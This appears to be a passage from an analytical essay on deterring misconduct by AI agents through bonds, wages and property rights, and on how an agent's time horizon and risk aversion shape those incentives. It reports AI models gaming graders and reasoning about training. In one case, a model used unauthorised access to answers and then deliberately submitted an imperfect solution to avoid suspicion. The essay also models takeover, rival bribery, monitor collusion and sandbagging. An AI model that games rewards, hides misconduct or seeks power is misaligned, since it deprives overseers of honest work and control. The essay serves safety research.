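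The rise in grader-following does not show how far ahead the models looked. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or want it in order to avoid being modified or to gain influence later. Their measure counts both as reward-seeking. The same method might distinguish the two motives if researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether an action would lower the reward in later episodes, while keeping the current episode's reward the same.

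The result may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear.

Two further studies from 2026 help explain how a trait can spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait becomes more common if it tends to occur together with success. In a small simulation, a program learned to choose among a fixed set of actions. The reward depended on the action's quality, and the actions also had a separate trait whose correlation with quality varied. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward rule stayed the same.

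Caring about later events could spread in this way. Training could make thinking about next week more common, without ever rewarding it, if models that do so also plan better within the task. It could become rarer if those models waste time or turn down cheating that would increase their reward. The simulation did not measure horizons, so it supports the mechanism but not a prediction in either direction. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common, which could in principle be applied to a model's horizon.

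The most direct sign of a longer horizon comes from GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape future models. For example, when deciding what to do, it took into account that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. The tests did not mention training or future models, and the researchers were not trying to produce this reasoning.

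This is evidence that a model can give some weight to events after the current episode without being told to. Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit came from elaborate reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. If so, training that scores a model one episode at a time can produce concern about later episodes as a by-product. But the behaviour was only occasional, and the model seemed to care about the conduct of its successors. The finding is no evidence that it would mind losing money after a task.

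A model's written reasoning also only partly shows its horizon. In the tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. OpenAI found that by the end of a training run focused on capabilities, some reasoning had become so elaborate that it was hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

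Even when a model's reasoning is clear, its motive can be ambiguous. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious. It could have been protecting its score on that task or worrying about what would happen after someone noticed.

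An agent may also know about a later loss without acting on it. *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes a model's ability to explain what would happen from how much that knowledge affects its choice at the time. After a long effort to get past an obstacle, an agent may give little weight to consequences that it could describe if asked. A model that correctly explains when it would forfeit its bond may therefore still act as if the bond did not exist, and only its choices with a bond at stake would show whether it does.

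## When a short horizon weakens deterrence and when it removes the temptation

An agent that ignores next week's forfeiture also ignores next week's profits. It can therefore be harder or easier to deter than a patient agent, depending on when the gain and the loss from misconduct arrive.

The table compares two agents. One has an objective that ends at five o'clock today, while the other values outcomes equally no matter when they occur. Both want money without limit and would trade the other prizes in the table for enough of it.

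| Gain | Loss | Example | Short-sighted agent | Patient agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before five | Before five | Skimming a payment when an accountant checks the books an hour later | A large enough bond deters it | A large enough bond deters it |
| Before five | After five | Cheating on a test that a program scores at once and an auditor reviews next month | No bond deters it | A large enough bond deters it |
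| After five | Before five | Slowly gathering influence in a company that checks its access logs every hour | No temptation | A large enough bond deters it |
| After five | After five | Slowly gathering influence in a company that reviews access once a year | No temptation | A large enough bond deters it |

The short-sighted agent is harder to deter only from cheating on the test. Both agents weigh skimming the payment in the same way, because the gain and the loss both arrive before five. Influence that is useful only next year is worth nothing to the short-sighted agent, so even a slight effort is enough to deter it from seeking that influence.

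An agent with a short horizon can still gain lasting power while pursuing something it wants today. If it takes over an administrator's account to finish a task by five, it still has the account tomorrow. The agent benefits today, so a yearly review would come too late to deter it.

Like cheating on the test, poor work that looks good can be rewarded before anyone finds the problem. An AI that does careless safety research, for example, gets its score at once, while the faults may take months to appear. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research expects AIs that mainly want to do well in training and evaluations, including reward seekers, to put effort only into what someone might check. It considers this the main near-term danger they pose.

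### How much of the gain and the detection comes in time

Most misconduct does not fall neatly on one side of the horizon. Suppose a breach brings a total gain of G, and a share g of it arrives before the horizon. Someone eventually detects the breach with probability p, and a share d of those detections comes before the horizon. The agent keeps its gain even if caught. At the horizon, it counts the bond as its own money unless it has already forfeited it. A bond of B then deters the short-sighted agent if dpB ≥ gG, which is the same as

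B ≥ (g/d) × (G/p).

A bond of only G/p is enough to deter the patient agent. A short horizon therefore weakens deterrence when g is larger than d and strengthens it when g is smaller.

The next table gives the smallest bond that deters a short-sighted agent with a ten-day horizon when G = $1,000 and p = 0.8. Detection delays follow the same pattern as in the deadline formula. Deterring the patient agent takes a bond of $1,250 in every case.

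| Gain within ten days | Detection takes 2 days on average | Detection takes 100 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,258 | $13,135 |
| $100 | $126 | $1,314 |
| $10 | $13 | $131 |

When detection is fast, the short horizon adds at most $8 to the required bond, and greatly reduces it if most of the gain comes late. When detection is slow and the whole gain is immediate, the short-sighted agent needs a bond more than ten times as large as the patient one does. If only a tenth of the gain arrives within the short horizon, the two agents need almost the same bond, because only about a tenth of detections happen within it.

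None of these bonds would work on an agent that counted only cash in hand if the bond stayed locked beyond the tenth day.

### Less reason to plot or hide

A short episode leaves little time for an ambitious plan. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives the example of an AI that receives its reward after building a single training environment. That AI probably couldn't seize power before then, and power gained later would be no use to it. An AI that cares only about the near term also has little reason to sabotage future models. But this protection depends on how long the AI thinks its episode lasts. If it treats its whole deployment as one episode, it might have time for a takeover.

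Redwood Research suggests that "honest tests" could expose an on-episode reward seeker, the most likely kind in the forecast described earlier. Developers would offer an AI full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, and tell it the truth about its situation. The AI would probably understand that misbehaving could stop its release. But if it cared only about reward in the current episode, it would have no stake in being released, so it should set that reward to the maximum anyway.

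The test might fail because the AI does not believe the offer, and training against bad results could teach it to distrust the next offer. The test would also be less likely to expose a model whose main goal is to be deployed.

Even without such tests, short-sighted agents may be easy to notice. Redwood Research describes them as "often too myopic to care about being caught eventually". This weakens the deterrent effect of a bond that settles late, but if an agent doesn't hide its misconduct, developers have a chance to close the loophole before the next episode. A patient agent that feared forfeiture might break the rules less often but hide it better when it did. However, Redwood Research warns that short-sighted agents' misconduct may never look serious enough to make developers much more cautious.

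Short-sighted agents could also help with detection. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, a monitor that wants only its own reward gains nothing by covering for the other copy. It should report a breach as soon as it sees one, which would increase d. This works only while developers can confirm the reports, since otherwise the monitor can't expect a reward for a correct one. The other copy might also promise the monitor a reward for staying silent, but a strictly short-sighted monitor would want it before its own episode ended.

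Short-term wants also often take little to satisfy. Carlsmith points out in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that a developer can easily make short-term rewards credible because it controls the conditions in which its AI works. But such rewards mainly influence an AI's short-term motives, and an AI that might attempt a takeover probably has longer-term ones too.

### Late penalties and early bribes

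Slow oversight does little to deter a short-sighted agent. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that needs 1,000 bad actions to copy itself out of a developer's computers. If the developer checks one action in 1,000 at random, it has about a 63% chance of checking at least one of the bad ones. But the AI might finish overnight, before anyone reads the alert. If its objective ended at midnight, a forfeiture the next morning would not deter it.

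Deferred pay has the same weakness. If an operator holds back $20 of a $100 fee for 90 days, an agent with a one-day horizon treats the job as paying $80. The other $20 does nothing to keep the agent honest, and the operator may have to raise the fee to get it to accept the job.

Outsiders can exploit an agent's short horizon. Suppose the operator promises an agent $200 next month for good conduct, and a rival offers it $5 today to leave a back door in a program. The short-sighted agent takes the $5. It has no use for a back door that only becomes valuable next year, but the rival can wait for that value and pay the agent now. A short horizon therefore protects against long-term schemes only if nobody with a longer horizon can pay the agent to take part.

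Redwood Research considers such manipulation one of four main ways these AIs could cause a catastrophe, because anyone trying to take power could satisfy them with so little. The operator can also pay the agent immediately, but must then outbid every rival, including those it never hears about. Carlsmith warns that a bidding war could drive up the price of cooperation.

Redwood Research speculates that AIs that care about later reward might help with a takeover because they expect the victors to reward them afterwards. The promise of such a reward would not tempt a strictly short-sighted agent.

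An agent's horizon may also grow after its release if a long-term goal spreads between copies, as described earlier. Redwood Research suggests that the spread could start with a single copy that adopted an ambitious goal by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task. It considers such spread the most plausible way for AIs working inside a company to directly cause a catastrophic loss of control, though still an unlikely one.

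The essay cites as a precedent a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X. That episode shows a strange trait can spread during deployment, but it is not evidence that horizons lengthen the same way.

If an agent's horizon lengthened, its bond could become far too small. In the table above, a $126 bond deters a short-sighted agent that gains $100 in the first ten days, if detection is fast. If the agent also counted the $900 it would gain later, the bond would have to be $1,250. Where the gain is immediate and detection is slow, a longer horizon would instead reduce the required bond from $13,135 to $1,250.

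### The proposal to give AIs a lasting stake

Some writers want AIs to have more to lose in the long run. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that once AIs outcompete people economically, human wealth will depend on the survival of today's laws, contracts and property rights. He thinks AIs are most likely to support these institutions if they benefit from them. He compares them to Americans with six-figure incomes, who give up about a fifth of their pay to support old people they have never met. These taxpayers pay because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse, but they might not if the tax rate were 99%.

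In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that capable AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. They argue that AIs without these rights have "nothing to lose", so penalties cannot deter them. If AIs had these rights, a court could fine them or bar them from some kinds of business.

Salib and Goldstein support this with a simple model in which humans and an AI can either trade or attack each other. If the AI attacks while the humans are still trading, it gets 5,000 and the game ends. Each round of trade earns it 3, so trading earns it more than attacking if trade lasts at least 1,667 rounds. The model ignores discounting, but they say that including it would generally only increase the number of rounds needed.

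That is true only if the AI is patient enough. If it multiplies the value of rewards by γ for each round of delay, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9995, this comes to 6,000, and trade overtakes the attack after about 3,583 rounds. At γ = 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000, so trade never overtakes the attack. With one trade a day, endless trade is worth more than the attack only if the AI discounts the future by less than about 20% a year.

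A fixed horizon brings back the last-period problem, since in the last round the AI cares about, it can get 5,000 by attacking or 3 by trading. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation requires a game with no set number of rounds.

These calculations assume that an attack pays off immediately. If the 5,000 arrived at least 511 rounds later, the AI with γ = 0.999 would value it at less than 3,000 and prefer to trade. Impatience therefore makes a quick seizure of resources more tempting and a slow takeover less so.

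Patience can also make an AI more willing to attack. Suppose an AI can either earn 3 a round forever from trade or try to seize power. Success would earn it 10 a round forever, starting after 1,000 rounds, and failure would earn it nothing. At γ = 0.999, it would attack only if its chance of success were above about 82%. At γ = 0.9999, about 33% would be enough.

Salib and Goldstein would reply that an attack destroys wealth while trade creates it, so an AI that seized power might not end up earning more. In their example, a war destroys a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the original total, so both would do better to divide everything peacefully. But they accept that this incentive for peace would disappear if an AI could win while losing almost nothing and no longer gained anything from trade with humans.

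To stop AIs from becoming that powerful, they suggest penalties for breaking rules against self-empowerment. Each penalty would depend on how much the violation helped the AI towards such power, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. As with a bond that matches the offender's gain, the penalty is based on what the AI gains, and a patient AI's gain includes everything it expects to get later.

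AIs' stake in property rights might protect humans even after human work had lost its value. In *The case for AI property rights*, guive argues that if AIs seized human property, they would undermine everyone's confidence in ownership, and each AI would have to worry about being next. Similarly, the other 49 American states could overpower Alaska and take its roughly $1 trillion of wealth, but the loss of trust in property rights would be an economic disaster for them too.

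guive accepts that the argument fails if one AI quickly becomes dominant, or if AIs coordinate so well that they do not need property law. It also fails for an AI whose objective ends tonight, because that AI has no reason to worry about who might lose their property next year.

Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. This is some evidence that a stake changes how people behave, but the participants presumably already cared about their future, so the trial does not show that a stake would make a short-sighted agent look further ahead.

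### When each approach is safer

A stake does not deter an AI that cares only about what happens today, because shares that it cannot sell before midnight are worth nothing to it. An AI that already plans years ahead will find large gains in the distant future tempting whether or not it owns anything. Giving it property does not create that temptation and gives it something to lose, but may also help it act on the temptation. Carlsmith makes the related point that long-term rewards cost more and are harder to guarantee than short-term ones, but appeal to the motives most likely to make an AI seek power.

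The two approaches therefore conflict mainly when developers can choose an agent's horizon. A short horizon is safer when detection is fast and the largest gains come late. For example, someone might check a payments agent's accounts every few minutes, while the agent's most dangerous option, gaining control of the company, would take several years.

A long horizon and a lasting stake are safer when the gain is immediate and detection is slow. An example might be an agent that is paid in full when it delivers software whose hidden faults take a year to appear. The forfeiture must still be enforceable by then, and the agent must not be pursuing a larger gain that would come later. A commenter on Patel's essay questions whether humans could keep the power to enforce such rules, since groups that lost all their economic power seem rarely, if ever, to have kept their political power.

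The choice is harder when detection is slow and the largest gains also come late. Suppose an agent can commit a $100 fraud today or begin a scheme that yields $1 million in five years. Auditors catch either offence with probability 0.8, but only after a year. A $125 bond deters a patient agent from the fraud, but deterring it from the scheme takes a bond of $1.25 million. A short-sighted agent commits the fraud whatever the bond, but has no reason to begin the scheme unless someone pays it today to take part. If the scheme could do irreversible damage and the operator can keep such offers from reaching the agent, the short-sighted agent is the better choice, despite the occasional loss of $100.

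## Giving AI agents modest wants and paying them to behave

A short horizon stops an agent from pursuing slow schemes, but it also makes late penalties useless. A developer could instead let the agent care about the future, train it to want only modest amounts of money, and pay it for as long as it behaves. If the agent were caught breaking the rules, its pay would stop, so its expected future wages would serve as its bond and it would not have to post one. The condition pL ≥ v still applies, but L is now the value the agent places on the lost pay.

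Limited wants weaken a bond by capping L, but they can also cap v. If an agent wants only what money can buy, and a few hundred dollars gives it nearly all the satisfaction it can get, then seizing a fortune is worth hardly more to it than earning a small wage.

### A small wage against everything

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill base Forethought's case for risk-averse AIs on this point. They recommend training AIs towards the CARA curve, counting both money in hand and the present value of future pay as wealth. In their main example, α is 0.01 per dollar and the AI's goals differ from its developers'. The AI can rebel by trying to escape human control and seize resources, which it thinks would give it a 50% chance of getting practically everything and a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. Its developers promise to pay it x dollars if it cooperates, but it thinks there is only a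 51% chance that they will keep their word.

Having everything is worth at most 1 to this AI, so rebelling is worth 0.5. Cooperating for a payment of x dollars is worth 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x passes 100 ln 51, or a little over $393. Forethought rounds this up to $394. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would cooperate only if offered about 98% of the universe.

If q is the AI's probability of being paid and s its probability of a successful rebellion, the payment has to satisfy

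x > (1/α) ln[q/(q − s)].

With s at 50%, the payment falls to about $240 when q is 55% and $81 when q is 90%. It rises to $622 when q is 50.1%, and no payment is enough when q is 50% or below. The deal therefore depends mostly on whether the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful AI might be too sure of winning. It hopes to make deals first with weaker AIs, which would have to consider that an apparent chance to rebel might be a test.

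The $394 is the present value of a wage of about 10 cents a day, paid indefinitely, to an AI that discounts later money at 10% a year. If the AI produces 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, the wage comes to about 1.2 cents per million tokens, or roughly 0.1% of what leading developers charge for their best models.

The total bill depends on whether copies of a model value each other's pay. If each copy values a dollar paid to another as much as a dollar of its own, paying one copy 10 cents a day is enough for all of them. If each cares only about its own money, every copy needs a wage. Forethought recommends paying every copy, since the work of an AI capable of rebelling would be worth far more than 10 cents a day.

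As in the bond formula under CARA, the AI's existing wealth cancels out, so saving its wages does not make it more willing to rebel. But this holds only if money can buy what the AI would gain by rebelling. Forethought suggests paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, partly as a margin for error. At $10 a day, the AI could save $500 in 50 days, and with that much saved, the threat of lost pay would hardly deter it from pursuing things that money cannot buy.

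### How modest the wants should be

The payment is inversely proportional to α. If α is 0.000001, the AI is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001, so it would seem close to risk-neutral in everyday decisions. Buying its cooperation in the main example would cost about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day. Forethought argues that this could still be a bargain for the work of a very capable AI.

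Making the AI too cautious causes a different failure. Suppose it can either cooperate for a promised $394, which it believes it has a 51% chance of receiving, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. At α = 0.01, cooperating is worth about 0.50 and stealing 0.09. At α = 0.1, cooperating is worth 0.51 and stealing 0.63, so the AI steals. It prefers stealing once α exceeds about 0.072, because $10 then gives it more than half of all the satisfaction it can get. A larger promise would not help, because cooperating can't be worth more than 0.51 at that level of trust.

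CARA also makes an agent extremely afraid of large losses. At α = 0.01, falling $500 into debt lowers its utility by about 147, while no gain can raise it by more than 1. An AI with CARA preferences over what it cares about might refuse any instruction that even slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe. Forethought replies that the AI could use its pay to soften a catastrophe, which it would value almost as much as preventing one. If it were more than 50% sure that it could receive and spend its pay in a catastrophe, it would accept an instruction that roughly doubled the risk. To accept a thousandfold increase, it would have to be more than 99.9% sure, so Forethought advises against combining CARA with a goal such as maximising welfare without constraints.

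### Pay that comes later

Some work is hard to judge at the time an AI delivers it, such as research on how to align later AIs. Forethought suggests promising to pay the AI later, once people can evaluate the work. If that takes five years and the AI discounts later money at 10% a year, the payment has to rise from $394 to about $633.

This modest increase assumes a patient AI. The table keeps the 50% and 51% chances and changes only how the AI values later money.

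| Discount rate | Daily wage, paid indefinitely | Single payment after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | $0.10 | $633 |
| 50% a year | $0.44 | About $3,000 |
| 1% a day | $4 | About $30 billion |
| Ignores everything after today | $394 | No payment is large enough |

The AI that ignores tomorrow must be paid the full $394 every day, because later wages are worth nothing to it. It needs this wage only if a rebellion could benefit it within the same day.

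Forethought argues that risk aversion also protects against rival bidders. If the AI thinks a rival is at most 50% likely to pay, it will prefer a 51% chance of $394 even to the rival's offer of the whole universe. But the rival might pay in advance. This AI values a 51% chance of $394 about as much as a certain $69, so it would accept $70 up front even if it were certain to lose its wages, unless it suspected a trap.

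Promising more would not help the developer much. Multiplying the promised $394 by 100 would raise the rival's price only from $69 to $71. Raising the AI's trust from 51% to 90% would raise that price to $214 without any change in the promised payment.

Trust is hard to build because developers control nearly everything an AI sees, and both developers and users make AIs offers that they don't intend to honour. Forethought first recommends actually paying AIs, in training as well as in use. Companies could also adopt honesty policies, set up teams to handle payments, or fund a trust with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests. Small payments help because a developer can afford to make many of them and build up a record of paying. That record gives an AI less reason to trust a promise of payment in five years, because society may have changed so much by then that nobody will pay.

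### Satisfying wants that cost little

This kind of deal can work even if the AI doesn't want money. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research proposes that developers find out which of an AI's unintended wants take little to satisfy, then satisfy nearly all of those wants unless they catch the AI undermining their control. For example, an AI might want a grader to give its work a high score. The developer can grant the score while giving up almost nothing, and the AI loses it if it is caught undermining the developer's control.

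An AI that wants a high score has less reason to cheat if it already has one. The alternative to giving it the score is to keep punishing it whenever it cheats. Redwood Research warns that each round of punishment may select for a version that is better at hiding, until the developer sees no misbehaviour.

Developers would find the right payment by experiment. They take a task of the kind the AI normally does and settle on a neutral outcome for being caught, such as an average reward. They also choose how nearly satisfied the AI should be, for example 99%. They then look for a payment S that makes the AI indifferent between two options:

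- receiving S for certain, perhaps with a bonus for good work
- taking a 99% chance of whatever cheap outcome it wants most, and otherwise getting the neutral outcome

For a CARA agent with α = 0.01 whose favourite cheap outcome was $1,000, S would be about $460. The developers repeat this on many tasks until they can predict S for new ones. They must be honest throughout and deliver what the AI chooses, because fake offers would teach it to distrust real ones.

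If all the AI's unintended wants are cheap, it should rebel only when its chance of success exceeds

(how nearly satisfied it is) × (its confidence that the developers will keep paying).

An AI that is 99% satisfied and 90% confident of being paid would therefore need about an 89% chance of success before it preferred to rebel. Forethought's $394 figure follows from the same rule. That payment brings the CARA agent to 98% of its maximum utility, and multiplying this by its 51% trust gives the 50% chance of success above which rebellion looks better.

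The scheme suits some short-sighted agents particularly well. If an agent only wants reward within the current episode, a developer can give it a high reward before each task ends. Wants that extend across tasks are harder to measure. If an AI wanted its weights stored permanently, for example, developers could not honestly repeat the experiment many times, because in the end they would either store the weights or not.

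Mallen tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6. The model received a draft of the proposal and a question about the role of the Stamp Act in the American Revolution. It could also choose between a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for good work, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it most wanted. In one of two runs it reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it rejected both options. It generally denied having preferences of its own. One run contained a mistake that made the donation at least as good as the alternative.

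Two short conversations reveal little about what the model wants, and an AI that was hiding its wants might have given the same answers. In a summary of its reasoning, the model wrote that it was not a reward-seeker "that secretly wants a number to go up". Redwood Research takes this as a sign that the model thought such wants would be unwelcome. If so, developers may have to convince AIs that they can admit to a harmless want without being penalized.

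### What could go wrong with a satisfied AI

An AI that is sure of nearly full reward may not work as hard. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI that gives up after its code fails the tests for the tenth time. Developers can measure any drop in effort before using the scheme widely, and a little extra training might remove it. But that training might also leave the AI dissatisfied with any reward they could easily give it.

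Forethought is less worried about effort. It points out that diminishing marginal utility describes how an agent chooses between gambles and doesn't determine how hard it will work for another dollar. People often work less when they are rich because they dislike effort, and developers might be able to train AIs without this dislike. The mathematical point is correct, but a model that learned from human writing may also have picked up human laziness, so only testing can show how hard it will work.

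Satisfying an AI's wants might also improve some of its work. If the desire for a high score makes an AI cut corners, giving it the score in advance could leave it to act on its wish to help. Redwood Research suggests that developers might then drop the bonus for good work, so that the AI would have no reason to make hard-to-check research look better than it is. This depends on the AI wanting to help.

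The scheme doesn't address ambitious wants that can never be satisfied, and the experiment finds only the wants that an AI is willing to reveal. An AI that hoped to gain power later could accept its payments and still do poor safety research on purpose. Redwood Research therefore says developers should be fairly confident that nearly all of an AI's unintended wants are easy to satisfy, which is much harder than finding one that is. Developers might also explain away a serious warning sign as another harmless preference.

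An AI may not believe the promise either. It knows that its developers could have planted its memories of past payments, and it may expect them to stop paying once they no longer need its trust. If its confidence that it would be paid fell from 90% to 50%, the chance of success at which it would rebel would fall from 89% to just under 50%. The AI might also overestimate its chance of success. The experiment uses a lottery with stated odds, so it would not measure how the AI judges its own abilities.

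### Training an agent to want less

Both proposals depend on what an AI wants, and developers do not have to take its wants as given. Forethought suggests paying AIs during ordinary reinforcement learning, with each payment calculated so that it raises the AI's CARA utility in proportion to the reward it has just earned. Leaving out discounting, the rule is

u(A_t) − u(A_(t−1)) = βr_t,

where A_t is the AI's total money after step t, r_t is the reward at that step and β is a constant. Because money is worth less to a richer agent, the same reward has to bring ever larger payments. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, an AI that starts with nothing gets $10.54 for its first unit of reward, $18.23 for its fifth and $69.31 for its ninth. β has to be small enough that the payments never run out of control.

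Under this rule, the behavior with the highest average reward also has the highest average utility, so developers can train for skill and caution at the same time. The rule distinguishes between attitudes to risk only if the total reward can take more than two values. It also counts only payments made during the episode, so unless episodes are very long, such training would give an AI no direct reason to value wages that arrive years later.

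Any training of this kind has to use small sums, while the choice that matters most might involve all the world's resources. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor et al., 2026) tests whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to high ones. Its benchmark, RiskAverseOOD, allows training only on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tests models on prizes of up to $10 million and on "astronomical" prizes, a range of 98 orders of magnitude in all. The prompts explain that the largest figures stand for correspondingly large amounts of real resources. In each astronomical situation, a "Cooperate" option offers a smaller but more likely gain, and a "Rebel" option offers a larger gain on average but is too risky for an agent with α = 0.01.

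Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B chose Cooperate in about 2% of astronomical situations. The results after low-stakes training depended on the method:

| Method | Cooperate at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | About 70% |
| The same, with some questions whose best options are exactly tied | About 70% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
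| Steering the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen3 models and in models from two other families. Caution can persist across an enormous change in scale, but a 30% failure rate is far too high for a safeguard. If a model had an independent 70% chance of cooperating at each opportunity to rebel, it would cooperate ten times in a row only about 3% of the time. The models were also answering questions about imaginary money, which is very different from turning down a real chance to escape.

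Dhoot and colleagues tried to make caution part of a model's character. They wrote twelve "constitutions", each a list of 8 to 13 first-person statements such as "I am content with enough". The constitutions differed in whether they described an identity or a procedure, how many worked gambles they included, and whether they spelled out points on the CARA curve. One copy of a model, with a constitution in its prompt, acted as a teacher. A second copy, without the constitution, learned to respond as the teacher would to 960 everyday decisions under uncertainty. None of these decisions used the benchmark's format of numbered gambles.

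With the best constitution for each model, the average rate of cautious choices across medium, high and astronomical stakes rose from 14% to 91% for Gemma-4-31B and from 10% to 86% for Gemma-4-12B, but only from 44% to 54% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 19% to 39% for Qwen3.8-27B. Constitutions that described an identity worked better than those that described a procedure on all four models, and adding worked examples usually made the training less effective.

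In the most successful case, training also made the model more likely to choose options like the $10 theft. The benchmark includes "steal" options that appeal to an agent with an α of 0.1 but not to one with an α of 0.01. After training with its best constitution, Gemma-4-31B chose them 38.5% of the time, up from 18%.

### A side effect on patience

The same training made the models more short-sighted. Dhoot and colleagues gave each model 1,000 two-option questions that test whether it prefers short-term reward. They also trained the models on three comparison characters. Two came from versions of a cautious constitution rewritten to describe a risk-neutral agent and a risk-seeking agent. The third was the keeper of a small-town mineral collection, whose description mentioned neither risk nor money. The table shows how often each model chose the short-term option.

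| Model | Before training | Average of the twelve cautious constitutions | Risk-neutral character | Risk-seeking character | Mineral keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.4% | 68.3% | 56.7% | 57.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 24.6% | 43.3% | 5.7% | 4.2% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32.9% | 71.7% | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.1% | 25.6% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 5.9% |

The average rose on all four models, and 47 of the 48 results were above the starting rate. On the two Qwen models, the mineral keeper also produced about half of the increase, so some of it may come from this kind of training in general. The rest seems to come from the characters' caution, since every model was far less short-sighted with the risk-neutral and risk-seeking characters than with the cautious ones.

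The constitution's wording also made a large difference. The constitution that made Gemma-4-12B most cautious raised its rate of short-term choices only from 24.6% to 27.8%, while another raised it to 67.2%. The best constitution for Gemma-4-31B raised its rate from 7.1% to 36.1%. Developers might be able to find a wording that makes a model cautious without making it very impatient, but they would have to test for both.

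A cautious agent can prefer early money without being impatient. At α = 0.01, having $500 is worth 0.993 out of a maximum of 1, so an agent that saw even a 1% chance of a later payment not arriving would take $500 today over any sum tomorrow. The models may have had this kind of doubt. They may also have taken on a timid or unambitious personality, which Forethought had said training for risk aversion might cause. The test does not distinguish between these explanations.

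Either way, the effect could make deferred pay less effective. Training an AI to accept $394 instead of a share of the universe saves little if the training also makes it unwilling to wait for the money. The short-term rates cannot be converted into discount rates, so the size of the problem is unknown. If training raised an AI's discount rate from 10% to 50% a year, the five-year payment would rise from $633 to about $3,000, which a developer could still afford. If the training made the AI stop caring about anything after the current task, no deferred payment would work.

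The remedy depends on why a promise of later pay fails to motivate the AI. A reliable record of payment could reassure an AI that doubts the promise, but one that does not care about next year needs to be paid now. Redwood Research's scheme can do this by paying at the end of each task. But if an auditor finds a hidden fault months later, the AI has already been paid for that task, and the only thing left to withhold is future pay, which it may not value.

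## Making the loss arrive while it still counts

When misconduct may take years to discover, employers can delay part of a worker's pay. In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed that police officers and other enforcers effectively post a bond when they join. Suppose an officer could take a $1,000 bribe with a 50% chance of getting caught. The officer pays a $2,000 entrance fee, earns 5% interest on it as extra salary, and gets the $2,000 back as a pension after an honest career. If the money would have earned 5% elsewhere, an honest officer loses nothing. The officer still has $2,000 to lose on the last day of work.

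In 1979 another economist, Edward Lazear, described a version that needs no entrance fee. A firm pays workers less than they produce when they are young and more when they are old, so a worker fired for shirking loses the better-paid years. The workers must trust the firm not to dismiss them once they become expensive. The firm also needs a fixed retirement age, since older workers would otherwise stay on at a wage above what they produce.

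A pension deters misconduct even on a worker's last day because the worker expects to be alive to collect it. An agent with an episode-limited objective doesn't value anything that happens after the episode, so the threat of losing a later payment would not deter it. Either the forfeiture has to happen before the episode ends, or the agent's objective has to cover a longer period.

### Settling before the task closes

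Under the Agentic Risk Standard, a job closes only after the evaluator has judged the work and the vault has returned or kept the collateral. A developer could therefore score its agent when the job closes instead of when the agent delivers. Hua and colleagues leave the deadlines for delivery, claims and disputes to the signed agreement, so the parties can keep them short.

Faster checks usually make more mistakes. The table compares three hypothetical checks on an agent that could steal $100 and keep it. Because honest agents can lose their bonds too, the smallest bond that deters theft is $100 divided by the difference between the percentage of stealing agents that lose their bonds and the percentage of honest agents that do.

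| Time the check takes | Thieves caught | Honest agents wrongly penalised | Smallest bond | Honest agent's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15% | $286 | $43 |
| One hour | 70% | 5% | $154 | $8 |
| One day | 80% | 1% | $127 | $1 |

If keeping the job open costs the agent $1 an hour, the one-hour check costs honest agents about $9 in all, compared with $43 for the instant check and about $25 for the one-day check. An appeal that restores the bond next week would be fairer to the bond's owner, but it would not improve the agent's incentives, because the refund would come too late for the agent to count it against the wrongful loss.

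Splitting the job into stages reduces the money at risk. If the agent could steal only $20 in each of five stages, and each stage settled before the next began, the same $31 bond could cover every stage in turn. But repeating the one-hour check at each stage would add five hours to the job instead of one. The last stage needs a full check too. In the catering contracts described earlier, suppliers stopped delivering once the remaining payments were too small to motivate them.

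Stages do not help when a fault takes a year to appear. Redwood Research suggests replacing the distant outcome with a chain of short-term forecasts. One forecaster estimates today what next month's forecast will be, next month's forecaster does the same, and the last one predicts the audit result. The agent could then lose part of its bond at the close, in proportion to the predicted chance that an audit will find a fault. If the forecast averaged 40% for thieves and 10% for honest agents, a $333 bond would deter the $100 theft. But the agent would have a reason to fool the forecaster. Redwood Research also warns that such incentives could make an AI more responsive to long-term manipulation by outsiders, and advises against making them most of the AI's reward.

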